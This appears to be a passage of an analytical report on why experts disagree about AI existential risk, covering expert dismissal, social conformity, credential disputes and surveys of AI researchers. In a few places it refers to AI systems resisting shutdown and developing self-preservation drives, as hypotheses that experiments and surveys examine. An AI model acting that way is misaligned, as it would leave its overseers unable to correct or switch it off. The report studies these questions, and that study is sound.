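Fisher and Severini argue that experts who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about philosophy and history. They trace the dispute to assumptions about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Hinton goes further and attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed". These explanations are partly right, but they understate how much of the argument measurement could settle.

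| Disagreement | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does each gain in AI capability bring the next one sooner? | Fact | Company data on research output, with computing power and staff accounted for |
| Do capable models resist shutdown in pursuit of a task? | Fact | Experiments that vary the instructions and the incentives |
| How quickly do people adopt AI in risky settings? | Fact | Records of deployment, firm by firm |
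| Has a language model with added tools reached human level? | Mostly definition | Agreement on the tasks and the permitted tools before the test |
| Has recursive self-improvement begun? | Mostly definition | A stated threshold |
| How much certainty should people demand before they act? | Value | Open argument about which mistake would be worse |
| How should people weigh present harms against a possible catastrophe? | Value | Open argument about whom each choice would protect |

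The row on self-improvement shows how much confusion a shared term can cause. The METR note reports that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI research done without people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the first definition but has not happened under the last. Cunningham and colleagues therefore dropped the term and wrote about self-sustaining acceleration instead.

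Values are harder to see because people tend to present them as facts. Two people may both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. One calls the risk speculative and wants better evidence before anyone restricts a useful technology, while the other thinks 5% is too high to accept, as it would be for an airplane flight. They have no factual disagreement for an experiment to resolve, but if the first says publicly that there is nothing to worry about, the second will take this as a claim about the evidence.

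## Theories of how dismissal could hinder or help discussion

### What a listener learns from a dismissal

Most people who hear an expert call AI risk nonsense cannot check the argument, so they treat the expert's verdict as evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much that evidence should change their beliefs. Suppose a listener thinks some risk has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is twice as likely to dismiss the risk if it is unreal as if it is real. The dismissal halves the odds to 1 to 18, so the listener's probability falls to 1 in 19, or about 5%.

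The same rule gives very different answers when the listener hears more than one expert, or an expert whose answer never varies.

| What the listener hears | Odds that the risk is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One dismissal | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
| Ten dismissals from experts who judged independently | 1 to 9,216 | 0.01% |
| Ten dismissals that all copy one source | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
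| A dismissal that the expert would make either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |

Dismissal is therefore not harmful in itself. If the expert is well informed, a listener who lowers their estimate to 5% will usually be closer to the truth than before. But a listener who mistakes ten repetitions of one person's judgment for ten separate judgments will become almost certain on the word of one person. Practitioners who had the same teachers and lived through the same AI winters probably have partly independent judgments, though it is hard to know how independent. Warnings can be overcounted in the same way. *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,171 signatures, but many of the signatories work together and have read the same arguments.

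If people reason roughly like this, a dismissal should make them less worried, but it should reassure them less once they learn that the expert is repeating someone else or has a stake in the answer. If an experiment found that dismissals did not change how worried people were, this mechanism could not be doing much harm. If dismissals reassured people just as much after they learned about the repetition or the stake, that would suggest they are overreacting to dismissals.

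### Silence among colleagues

Researchers who already have an opinion may be influenced less by an expert's evidence than by the fear of looking foolish. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to react as a student alone, at least one would have reacted in about 98% of groups.

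Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, sees calm faces, and concludes that the others are not worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it ends this because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists. Researchers waiting until it is respectable to worry would then wait too long.

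Yudkowsky's evidence about AI researchers is mostly an anecdote. At a conference, a panel of famous researchers was agreeing that AGI was very far off, except for two who kept quiet. Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two panelists tentatively offered answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence had come from a wish to sound sober rather than from a forecast. That could be right, but people also hesitate over hard questions in public, and the two who kept quiet about AGI may have agreed with the others.

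Nine years later, his forecast looks partly right. People still dispute every sign, but the extinction statement of 2023 showed that worrying in public had become acceptable without an alarm. Yudkowsky allowed that talk of AGI within ten years might become acceptable "very soon before the end", so someone who thinks AGI is imminent can say that this change also fits his forecast.

Surveys can test whether pluralistic ignorance explains silence about AI risk by comparing how worried researchers are with how worried they think their colleagues are. If their guesses are accurate and they still say nothing, something else is keeping them quiet, such as the incentives some researchers describe in interviews.

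In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, a small change in one person can silence a whole group. Each person acts once a certain number of others have acted, and that number is the person's threshold. Suppose ten researchers are worried about AI, and their thresholds for saying so are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first speaks unprompted, which is enough for the second to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. Now suppose a famous colleague ridicules such worries beforehand, and the first researcher's threshold rises from 0 to 1. She waits for someone else to start, nobody does, and all ten stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey of the researchers' attitudes would hardly distinguish the group that speaks from the group that doesn't.

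This group is fragile because only one person is willing to speak first. If two people had thresholds of 0 and the other eight had thresholds from 1 to 8, ridicule could silence either of the two and the remaining nine would still speak. Dismissal should therefore do the most damage in a small or new field, and much less once hundreds of people have signed a public statement. Ridicule could also lower someone's threshold by annoying them enough to answer. The model doesn't describe researchers if they speak up at the same rate however many colleagues have already done so.

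Neither theory applies only to people who fear AI. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes the opposite pressure, on people who doubt that AGI is coming. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who shares those doubts, writes that in the policy and legal conversations he has joined, people who raise them apologize for sounding like skeptics and insist that they are not. This is one person's impression, but the model predicts the same behavior wherever most participants appear to be worried.

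### Who counts as an expert

The testimony example assumes that the listener can recognize an expert. Practitioners and safety researchers disagree about who the experts on AI risk are, and each group has a reason to prefer a definition of "expert" that includes its own members.

Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists win such contests. He used the term "boundary work" for how they build public authority by contrasting science with activities they present as unscientific. Boundary work can bring them jobs and funding, keep rivals from getting either, and protect research from political control.

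One of Gieryn's cases is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on whom scientists were competing with. Against the church, Tyndall said that science was empirical and practically useful. He said it was theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer, when he compared scientists with engineers, who had steam engines and telegraphs. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of lying, because science is both. Tyndall chose whichever true description favored scientists at the time.

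Gieryn's case from early 19th-century Edinburgh is closer to the dispute over AI. Anatomists there shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. William Hamilton, a philosopher who sided with the anatomists, challenged the phrenologist George Combe to find one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on the theory. Combe answered that most experts had already expressed contempt for phrenology and so could not judge it fairly. He invited the public to observe nature and decide for themselves. Combe failed to get a chair at the university or to form a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. His complaint is much like one that AI safety researchers make today, but phrenology was wrong, which shows that a field can treat outsiders unfairly and still be right about their theory.

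Writing code is the usual credential in the AI dispute. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes a frequent argument that many top safety researchers do not write code and are therefore unqualified to judge the risk. It replies that nobody has to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic. This reply is convincing about what a dangerous AI could do to people, but less so about whether engineers are close to building one, because technical knowledge helps in judging that.

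People who worry about AI risk also dispute who counts as an expert. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts established AI researchers who doubt the risk under the heading "Wrong Experts", on the grounds that an AI researcher is not necessarily a safety expert, just as a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes that comparison and reports a survey of AI experts in which 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, and those more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. It suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the risk, so the correlation could arise even if the reading changed no one's mind.

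If the argument is boundary work, people will demand credentials from opponents but not from allies. Someone who applies the same standard to both is probably trying to find out who knows the most. By a consistent standard, a practitioner who ignores Yudkowsky because he is self-taught should also ignore Pinker, who is a psychologist. A safety researcher who ignores LeCun because he works on capabilities should have given little weight to Hinton's first warnings, since Hinton was known for his work on neural networks.

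In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, argues that the people most certain about a technology are its committed users, who rely on knowledge about it without producing it. The people who produce that knowledge see its uncertainties clearly, and outsiders who distrust the whole project are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the committed users are at the bottom of a dip, which is the certainty trough.

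Applying MacKenzie's theory to AI requires deciding who is closest to AGI. Gieryn's theory leaves that open, because it treats closeness as something each side claims to gain authority. Employees of the leading companies can say that they are closest because they work with unreleased models. In that case, practitioners who build products on other people's models would be in the trough, and their calm would deserve less weight. Academic practitioners can answer that they understand the methods best and that the overconfident users are the executives and enthusiasts who promise superintelligence. Safety researchers can say that they are closest to the part that matters, which is how these systems fail.

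Even if everyone agreed on who was closest to the work, the theory would predict only that those people are less certain, not what they are uncertain about. An engineer who knows a missile well may doubt that it will hit its target, and an AI researcher may likewise doubt that a model works as well as its maker claims or that it will stay under control. An insider who is sure of catastrophe fits the theory as badly as one who is sure of safety, and a survey in which the people nearest the work were the most certain would count against it.

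Yudkowsky gives a separate reason to distrust insiders on timing. Companies pay people at the frontier to do what is difficult with today's tools, so progress always feels difficult to them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they built a working airplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw one. But in both of these cases the breakthrough came. Simon, who was as close to AI as anyone in 1957, expected progress to come sooner than it did.

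### Doubt and alarm as political tools

All these mechanisms can operate when everyone is sincere. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) discusses doubt that people express to protect an interest, which Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, calls "politicized skepticism". He doesn't expect a sharp line between politicized and ordinary doubt, because the same person can want both to protect an interest and to understand the subject. He also warns that others can use an honest skeptic's doubts dishonestly.

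Baum's main precedent is the tobacco industry. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes how executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, worried that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. This strategy was aimed at officials and the public, who might put off regulation if the science seemed unsettled. Baum notes that industries and opponents of regulation later used it on acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the historian Naomi Oreskes extends the comparison to technology companies and AI.

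Baum thinks the strategy could work even better for superintelligence. Many of the people who know most about AI are also the ones who would build it, as if tobacco agronomists had done the research on cancer. The uncertainty is also harder to resolve. Climate projections rest partly on physics that students can demonstrate in a laboratory, but intelligence has no comparably simple theory, and fully testing a dangerous superintelligence could itself be catastrophic. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where the public would hear the argument.

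Baum's second motive, protecting the AI field's reputation and funding from another AI winter, doesn't require a company's involvement. The two motives should produce somewhat different statements. A company can profit from talk of powerful AI, so it would mainly cast doubt on the danger. An academic who fears another cycle of hype and disappointment would be more likely to question whether superintelligence is possible. Baum expected the academic motive to matter less during a boom, when nobody in AI has to defend the field's value or struggle to find a job.

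When Baum looked for politicized skepticism in 2018, he found little. Skeptics were not running advertising campaigns, and much of the discussion was constructive. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump but apologized for it. In a survey of 45 AGI projects, only two dismissed the risks. The most significant hints of politicized skepticism came from academics who played down hype to protect the field. Someone had suggested that Mark Zuckerberg's skepticism served Facebook's interests, but Baum treated this as conjecture. He took no position on whether the skeptics were right.

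Comparing a company's public statements with what its own experts believe can help show that its skepticism is politicized. Baum gives the example of ExxonMobil, whose publicity campaigns professed doubt about climate science that its own scientists had confirmed. A similar gap at an AI company would be strong evidence of politicized skepticism. If a skeptic keeps the same opinion after it starts to harm their interests, that is evidence against an ulterior motive.

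Critics of the industry also argue the reverse, that companies benefit from warnings about AI risk. According to Kayser-Bril, most industries ask for more evidence of present harm, while AI executives draw attention to future catastrophe. He says this makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only ones able to control what they build. He points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed one. That September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and praised the American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. He says she went on to push for weakening much of the EU's AI Act. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that the warnings cast executives as reluctant guardians of humanity, a role that requires huge investment and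 very little regulation.

Kayser-Bril doesn't insist on a conspiracy. He thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. But the order of events is weak evidence that the warnings caused the policy, because von der Leyen could have had other reasons for weakening the law. O'Sullivan's account has a different problem. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI put its most forceful obligations on the largest and most capable models, and those are the models that the companies issuing warnings build. That is an odd outcome for a campaign to avoid regulation, though big companies can bear the cost of rules more easily than small rivals can. O'Sullivan also traces the idea of superintelligence back through Yudkowsky to Good in the 1960s, long before anyone had such a product to sell. Commercial interest may explain why companies repeat the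 warnings, but it can't explain where they came from. (Accusations that AI companies were trying to capture their regulators became part of the policy disputes of 2026.)

If critics accept both theories without testing them, they can accuse a company of copying the tobacco industry when it plays down the risk and of advertising when it warns about it. A company's actions against its own interests, such as supporting a binding rule that would delay its product, are better evidence of sincerity. Even proof of a motive establishes less than people often suppose. In the testimony example, a listener who learns that the expert would have dismissed the risk regardless should return to 10%, but has no reason to go higher.

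### Blunt skepticism and underclaiming

Salvaggio argues that discussions of AI risk need skeptics because believers don't check one another enough. He has heard speakers at AGI conferences confuse progress in language models with progress in very different kinds of AI. He has also heard a presenter suggest that AI was disrupting the market less than expected and then answer questions as if it were causing immense economic damage. A skeptic in the audience can ask which system and which evidence the speaker means. Salvaggio adds that believing AGI is near can be dangerous even if AGI isn't near, because people may trust brittle systems with decisions that those systems handle badly.

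His own view of AI as fragile and "hopelessly stupid" was already debatable in October 2025, and the results of 2026 have made it harder to defend, but his argument for including skeptics in the discussion doesn't depend on it. Dreyfus helped the field in 1965 by comparing its predictions with what its programs could do, and Chollet's tests turned a complaint about language models into something researchers could measure. Bluntness can make a skeptic's claim easier to check, as with LeCun's flat prediction about the object on the table, which soon proved wrong. But this works only when the blunt statement is specific, because the other side can't test a remark like "Complete B.S."

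If skepticism helps in this way, it should lead the people it criticizes to make narrower claims and clearer predictions. If they just return the insult or stop listening, the bluntness has only harmed the discussion.

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021), then a researcher at New York University working on natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text, warns that efforts to fight hype can go too far. He defines underclaiming as making scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. For example, in 2017 two researchers showed that adding misleading sentences to a reading test could fool the leading systems of the day. The best system they studied scored only 39 and 50 out of 100 on two versions of the altered test. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 and 77, but later papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described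 current technology.

Delays in studying new models make this worse. Bowman sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed modern-style language models, and none studied a model newer than the summer of 2019. Five looked only at BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one set of Winograd schemas, while the newer DeBERTa got 96%. A member of Yudkowsky's panel had picked this kind of test as one that AI would not do well on within two years. A reader of the 2021 literature would have seen the weaknesses of old models alongside the successes of new ones, and might well have doubted the successes.

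Some tests also exaggerate failure by design. If researchers build a test only from questions that a model got wrong, the model will score zero, however capable it is. People disagree about the right answer to many language questions, so researchers could build a test on which a careful person scores zero. Bowman says absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability.

He expects two kinds of harm. First, researchers who worry about biased software may emphasize its limitations to discourage its use. But a company that sees its hiring software working has little reason to trust critics who claim such systems don't understand language, and it may then ignore the same critics when they correctly say the software is biased. Second, dismissal hinders preparation for more powerful systems, because officials won't plan for abilities they have heard AI lacks. He cites Ng's remark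 about overpopulation on Mars as an example of this complacency.

Bowman accepts that hype is real and harmful. One of his examples is a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. He also says that if fears of catastrophe rest on misunderstandings, it would be very valuable for language researchers to correct them. He objects to inaccurate skepticism, so Salvaggio could accept most of his argument.

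Bowman's evidence of harm is weak. He documents the misleading citations well, but he gives no case of a company or government that stopped listening to researchers because of them. The mistakes also may not all have come from a wish to fight hype. One paper he discusses cited an argument about the limits of language models to motivate its own new training technique, and researchers presenting an improvement always have a reason to make existing systems look bad. To test his central claim, a study could measure whether people trust an expert less about bias after that expert has been wrong about capability.

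In the meantime, he proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model it was, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He applies this rule only to failures because developers deliberately reproduce a model's successes in the next generation and try to get rid of its failures. A skeptic can follow the rule and still be blunt, and readers can tell when a newer model has made the criticism outdated.

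## Surveys of what practitioners believe

LeCun puts his p(doom) below 1% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts his at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Surveys suggest that neither estimate represents the views of most AI researchers, though the results depend heavily on what the survey asks and who replies.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their forecasts for milestones such as an AI-written song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's new one. Respondents also answered questions about catastrophe, including one on the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly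 permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

So at least half of them put the risk at five or more times LeCun's upper limit. In the same wave, 68% thought that good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Most of these people would not fit neatly into either the "doomer" or the "booster" camp.

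AI Impacts collected the next wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project's website wrongly calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time; the 2023 wave was larger. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the main figures. The timeline question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

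| Wave | Respondents | Year by which such machines are 50% likely | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% on the general question |

The median answer to the general question doubled in a year, which exaggerates how much opinion moved. People like round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median, which is the middle respondent's answer, can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. The mean rose by about two points, to 18.3%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In the 2024 wave, 51% did so across three wordings, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. LeCun's position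 is therefore a minority one, though Yampolskiy's is much further from the middle of the field.

Researchers who agree there is a risk still disagree about what to do. When asked in the 2024 survey what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety, and they must include many who did not choose a slower pace.

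Respondents gave these answers before METR's findings about Anthropic, the intrusion into Hugging Face and the other events of 2026. In the much smaller but more recent Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not plausible at all. Almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it, in what may be the same poll. Even so, 48.5% of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

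### Who replies

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Roughly 760 respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk negligible, less than 4% of the researchers invited would hold that view. That assumption is implausible, but it shows how much any estimate of researchers' concern depends on why people reply.

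Self-selection can shift an average substantially. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard University answered a very similar question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers in 2023. The audience was a different population and answered more than two years later, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI catastrophe are probably also more worried than most.

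AI Impacts tries to avoid over-representing people who are concerned about AI risk. According to Grace's *FAQ* for AI Impacts on the 2023 wave, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Respondents received $50, which should attract people uninterested in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few unconcerned people can have quit after seeing what the survey was about.

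Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared AI, so activists choosing to respond cannot explain the result.

This is weaker evidence about skeptics who refused to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link for explaining why. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected that the survey could help campaigns to slow AI, and another that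 long-term risks would get attention at the expense of systemic problems. Twelve people are far too few to show how common such refusals are.

Other gaps in the sample may make researchers look less worried than they are. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did gave higher median risk estimates. The 2024 survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies.

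Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences. She ignored its survey invitation in 2023, as she ignores most requests from strangers to do work. She suspects that the people who respond to such surveys are mostly junior and have fewer emails to answer. If so, a survey could represent the field's authors fairly well and still miss its most influential members.

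### Framing and funding

Dietterich objected mainly to the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and that this drew attention away from more urgent problems. Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

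Both are partly right. A question that gives no mechanism can't show whether respondents have a plausible one in mind. But Grace points out that people had often claimed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and a survey can refute that claim without establishing the size of the risk.

Critics also pointed out that some of AI Impacts' funding came from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that wants to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with its influence on the field's agenda. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.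 In the FAQ she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular funder. A funder's interest is a good reason to check a survey's methods, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2024 wave, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the forecast was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why they are 56 years apart.

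Probabilities of extinction may be just as unstable. AI Impacts cites a 2023 study in which some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that she knows of only one study with this result, and that a researcher who meant a tiny probability but wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Her reply is reasonable, but the 5% and 10% medians are still rough expressions of concern rather than measured failure rates.

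Questions that don't ask for a probability avoid this problem, and the answers to some of them also show substantial concern, such as the 72% who wanted more safety research. In the 2025 survey by Severin Field that compares LeCun with Yampolskiy, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

University College London (UCL) ran a survey in the summer of 2024 that gives a very different impression. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that AI Impacts treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and that its probability questions hide researchers' uncertainty and diversity. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand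 into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

Karanam, who did most of the sorting, gives the full results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use was the most common concern (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named hype (5.1%) or the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%), and 1.4% said that nothing worried them. One respondent was worried about people deploying "stupid" AI for their own benefit, not about a rogue superintelligence.

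Splitting answers into these categories may understate concern about advanced AI. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, and 1.0% about people losing their agency to AI. Combined with existential risk, these make up at most 8.4%, because one answer could count in several categories. That is still a small minority, and would rank roughly fourth as a single category.

This survey also reached a different mix of people. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. UCL did not pay respondents. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts it at 4%, which counts only the 4,260 people whose answers the team analyzed. She prefers the 15% response rate of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but that rate counts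 anyone who answered at least one question, so it is fairer to compare it with 7.6%.

But most of the contrast probably comes from differences between the questions. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is almost certain to flood the internet with misinformation and has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. She may well tell UCL that misinformation worries her most, because it is happening now and she can do something about it. She would then be among the 97% who did not name existential risk. If AI Impacts surveyed her too, she would be among the 51% who put that risk at 10% or more.

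An open question also records what people already have in mind, while a probability question makes everyone think about extinction, including people who would never have raised it. Some of them may then give a probability they hadn't considered before. In a third type of question, people rate many concerns separately. When AI Impacts did this in 2024, its respondents ranked their worries in much the same order as UCL's did. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI-made misinformation, 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% in powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

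| What the survey asked | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the one thing that worries you most | O’Donovan and colleagues | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Rate your concern about powerful AI with badly chosen goals | AI Impacts, 2024 | 46% substantial or extreme |
| Give the probability of extinction or a similar outcome | AI Impacts, 2024 | 51% said at least 10% |
| Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | Field | 77% agreed |

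These figures are compatible, because very few researchers name extinction as their main worry but a large share consider it a serious possibility. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, rather than as a potential superintelligence. That conclusion goes further than their question allows, since someone who worries most about fraud or jobs may still think superintelligence is possible. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 51% of the same respondents considered AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed.

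Researchers can also see great danger and great benefit at once. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. In UCL's own survey, 87% of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. A practitioner who sounds cheerful about AI in public may therefore sincerely believe that its benefits outweigh its risks and still consider the worst case possible.

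Researchers also don't seem to want less discussion of AI's dangers. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that they thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. They probably had in mind mostly risks such as misuse and misinformation, so this isn't evidence that they want more discussion of extinction.

### Where the skeptics have more support

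Far more practitioners share LeCun's technical opinions than share his dismissal of the risk. In an AAAI survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76% of 475 members said that scaling up current AI methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Even in October 2026, after a year of rapid progress, 52.4% of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough.

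When a prominent practitioner says that language models alone won't reach human level, a listener can reasonably take this as a common view in the field, but would be wrong to assume that the field also shares his view of the risk. This mistake is easy to make when journalists quote both opinions from the same person.

Sizable minorities also accept several common arguments against worrying. Field found that 43% of his respondents thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

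People can think AI risks are overstated and still take them seriously. Since 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said that people overstate those risks, at least 20% must have agreed with both. A count of "skeptics" would group these respondents with people who dismiss the subject entirely.

### What separates worried from unworried researchers

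To find out why experts disagree so much, Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds were academics. He defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, which he based on objections researchers had raised in earlier interviews. They also said how well they knew several concepts from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

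The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and gave safety research a higher priority. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AI off at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted it built rated it at 1.8.

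These clusters are only tendencies in a small sample, and many of Field's respondents must have held some beliefs from both.

Field's suggestion that skepticism may come from not knowing the research rests on correlations. The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (R = −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one). Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

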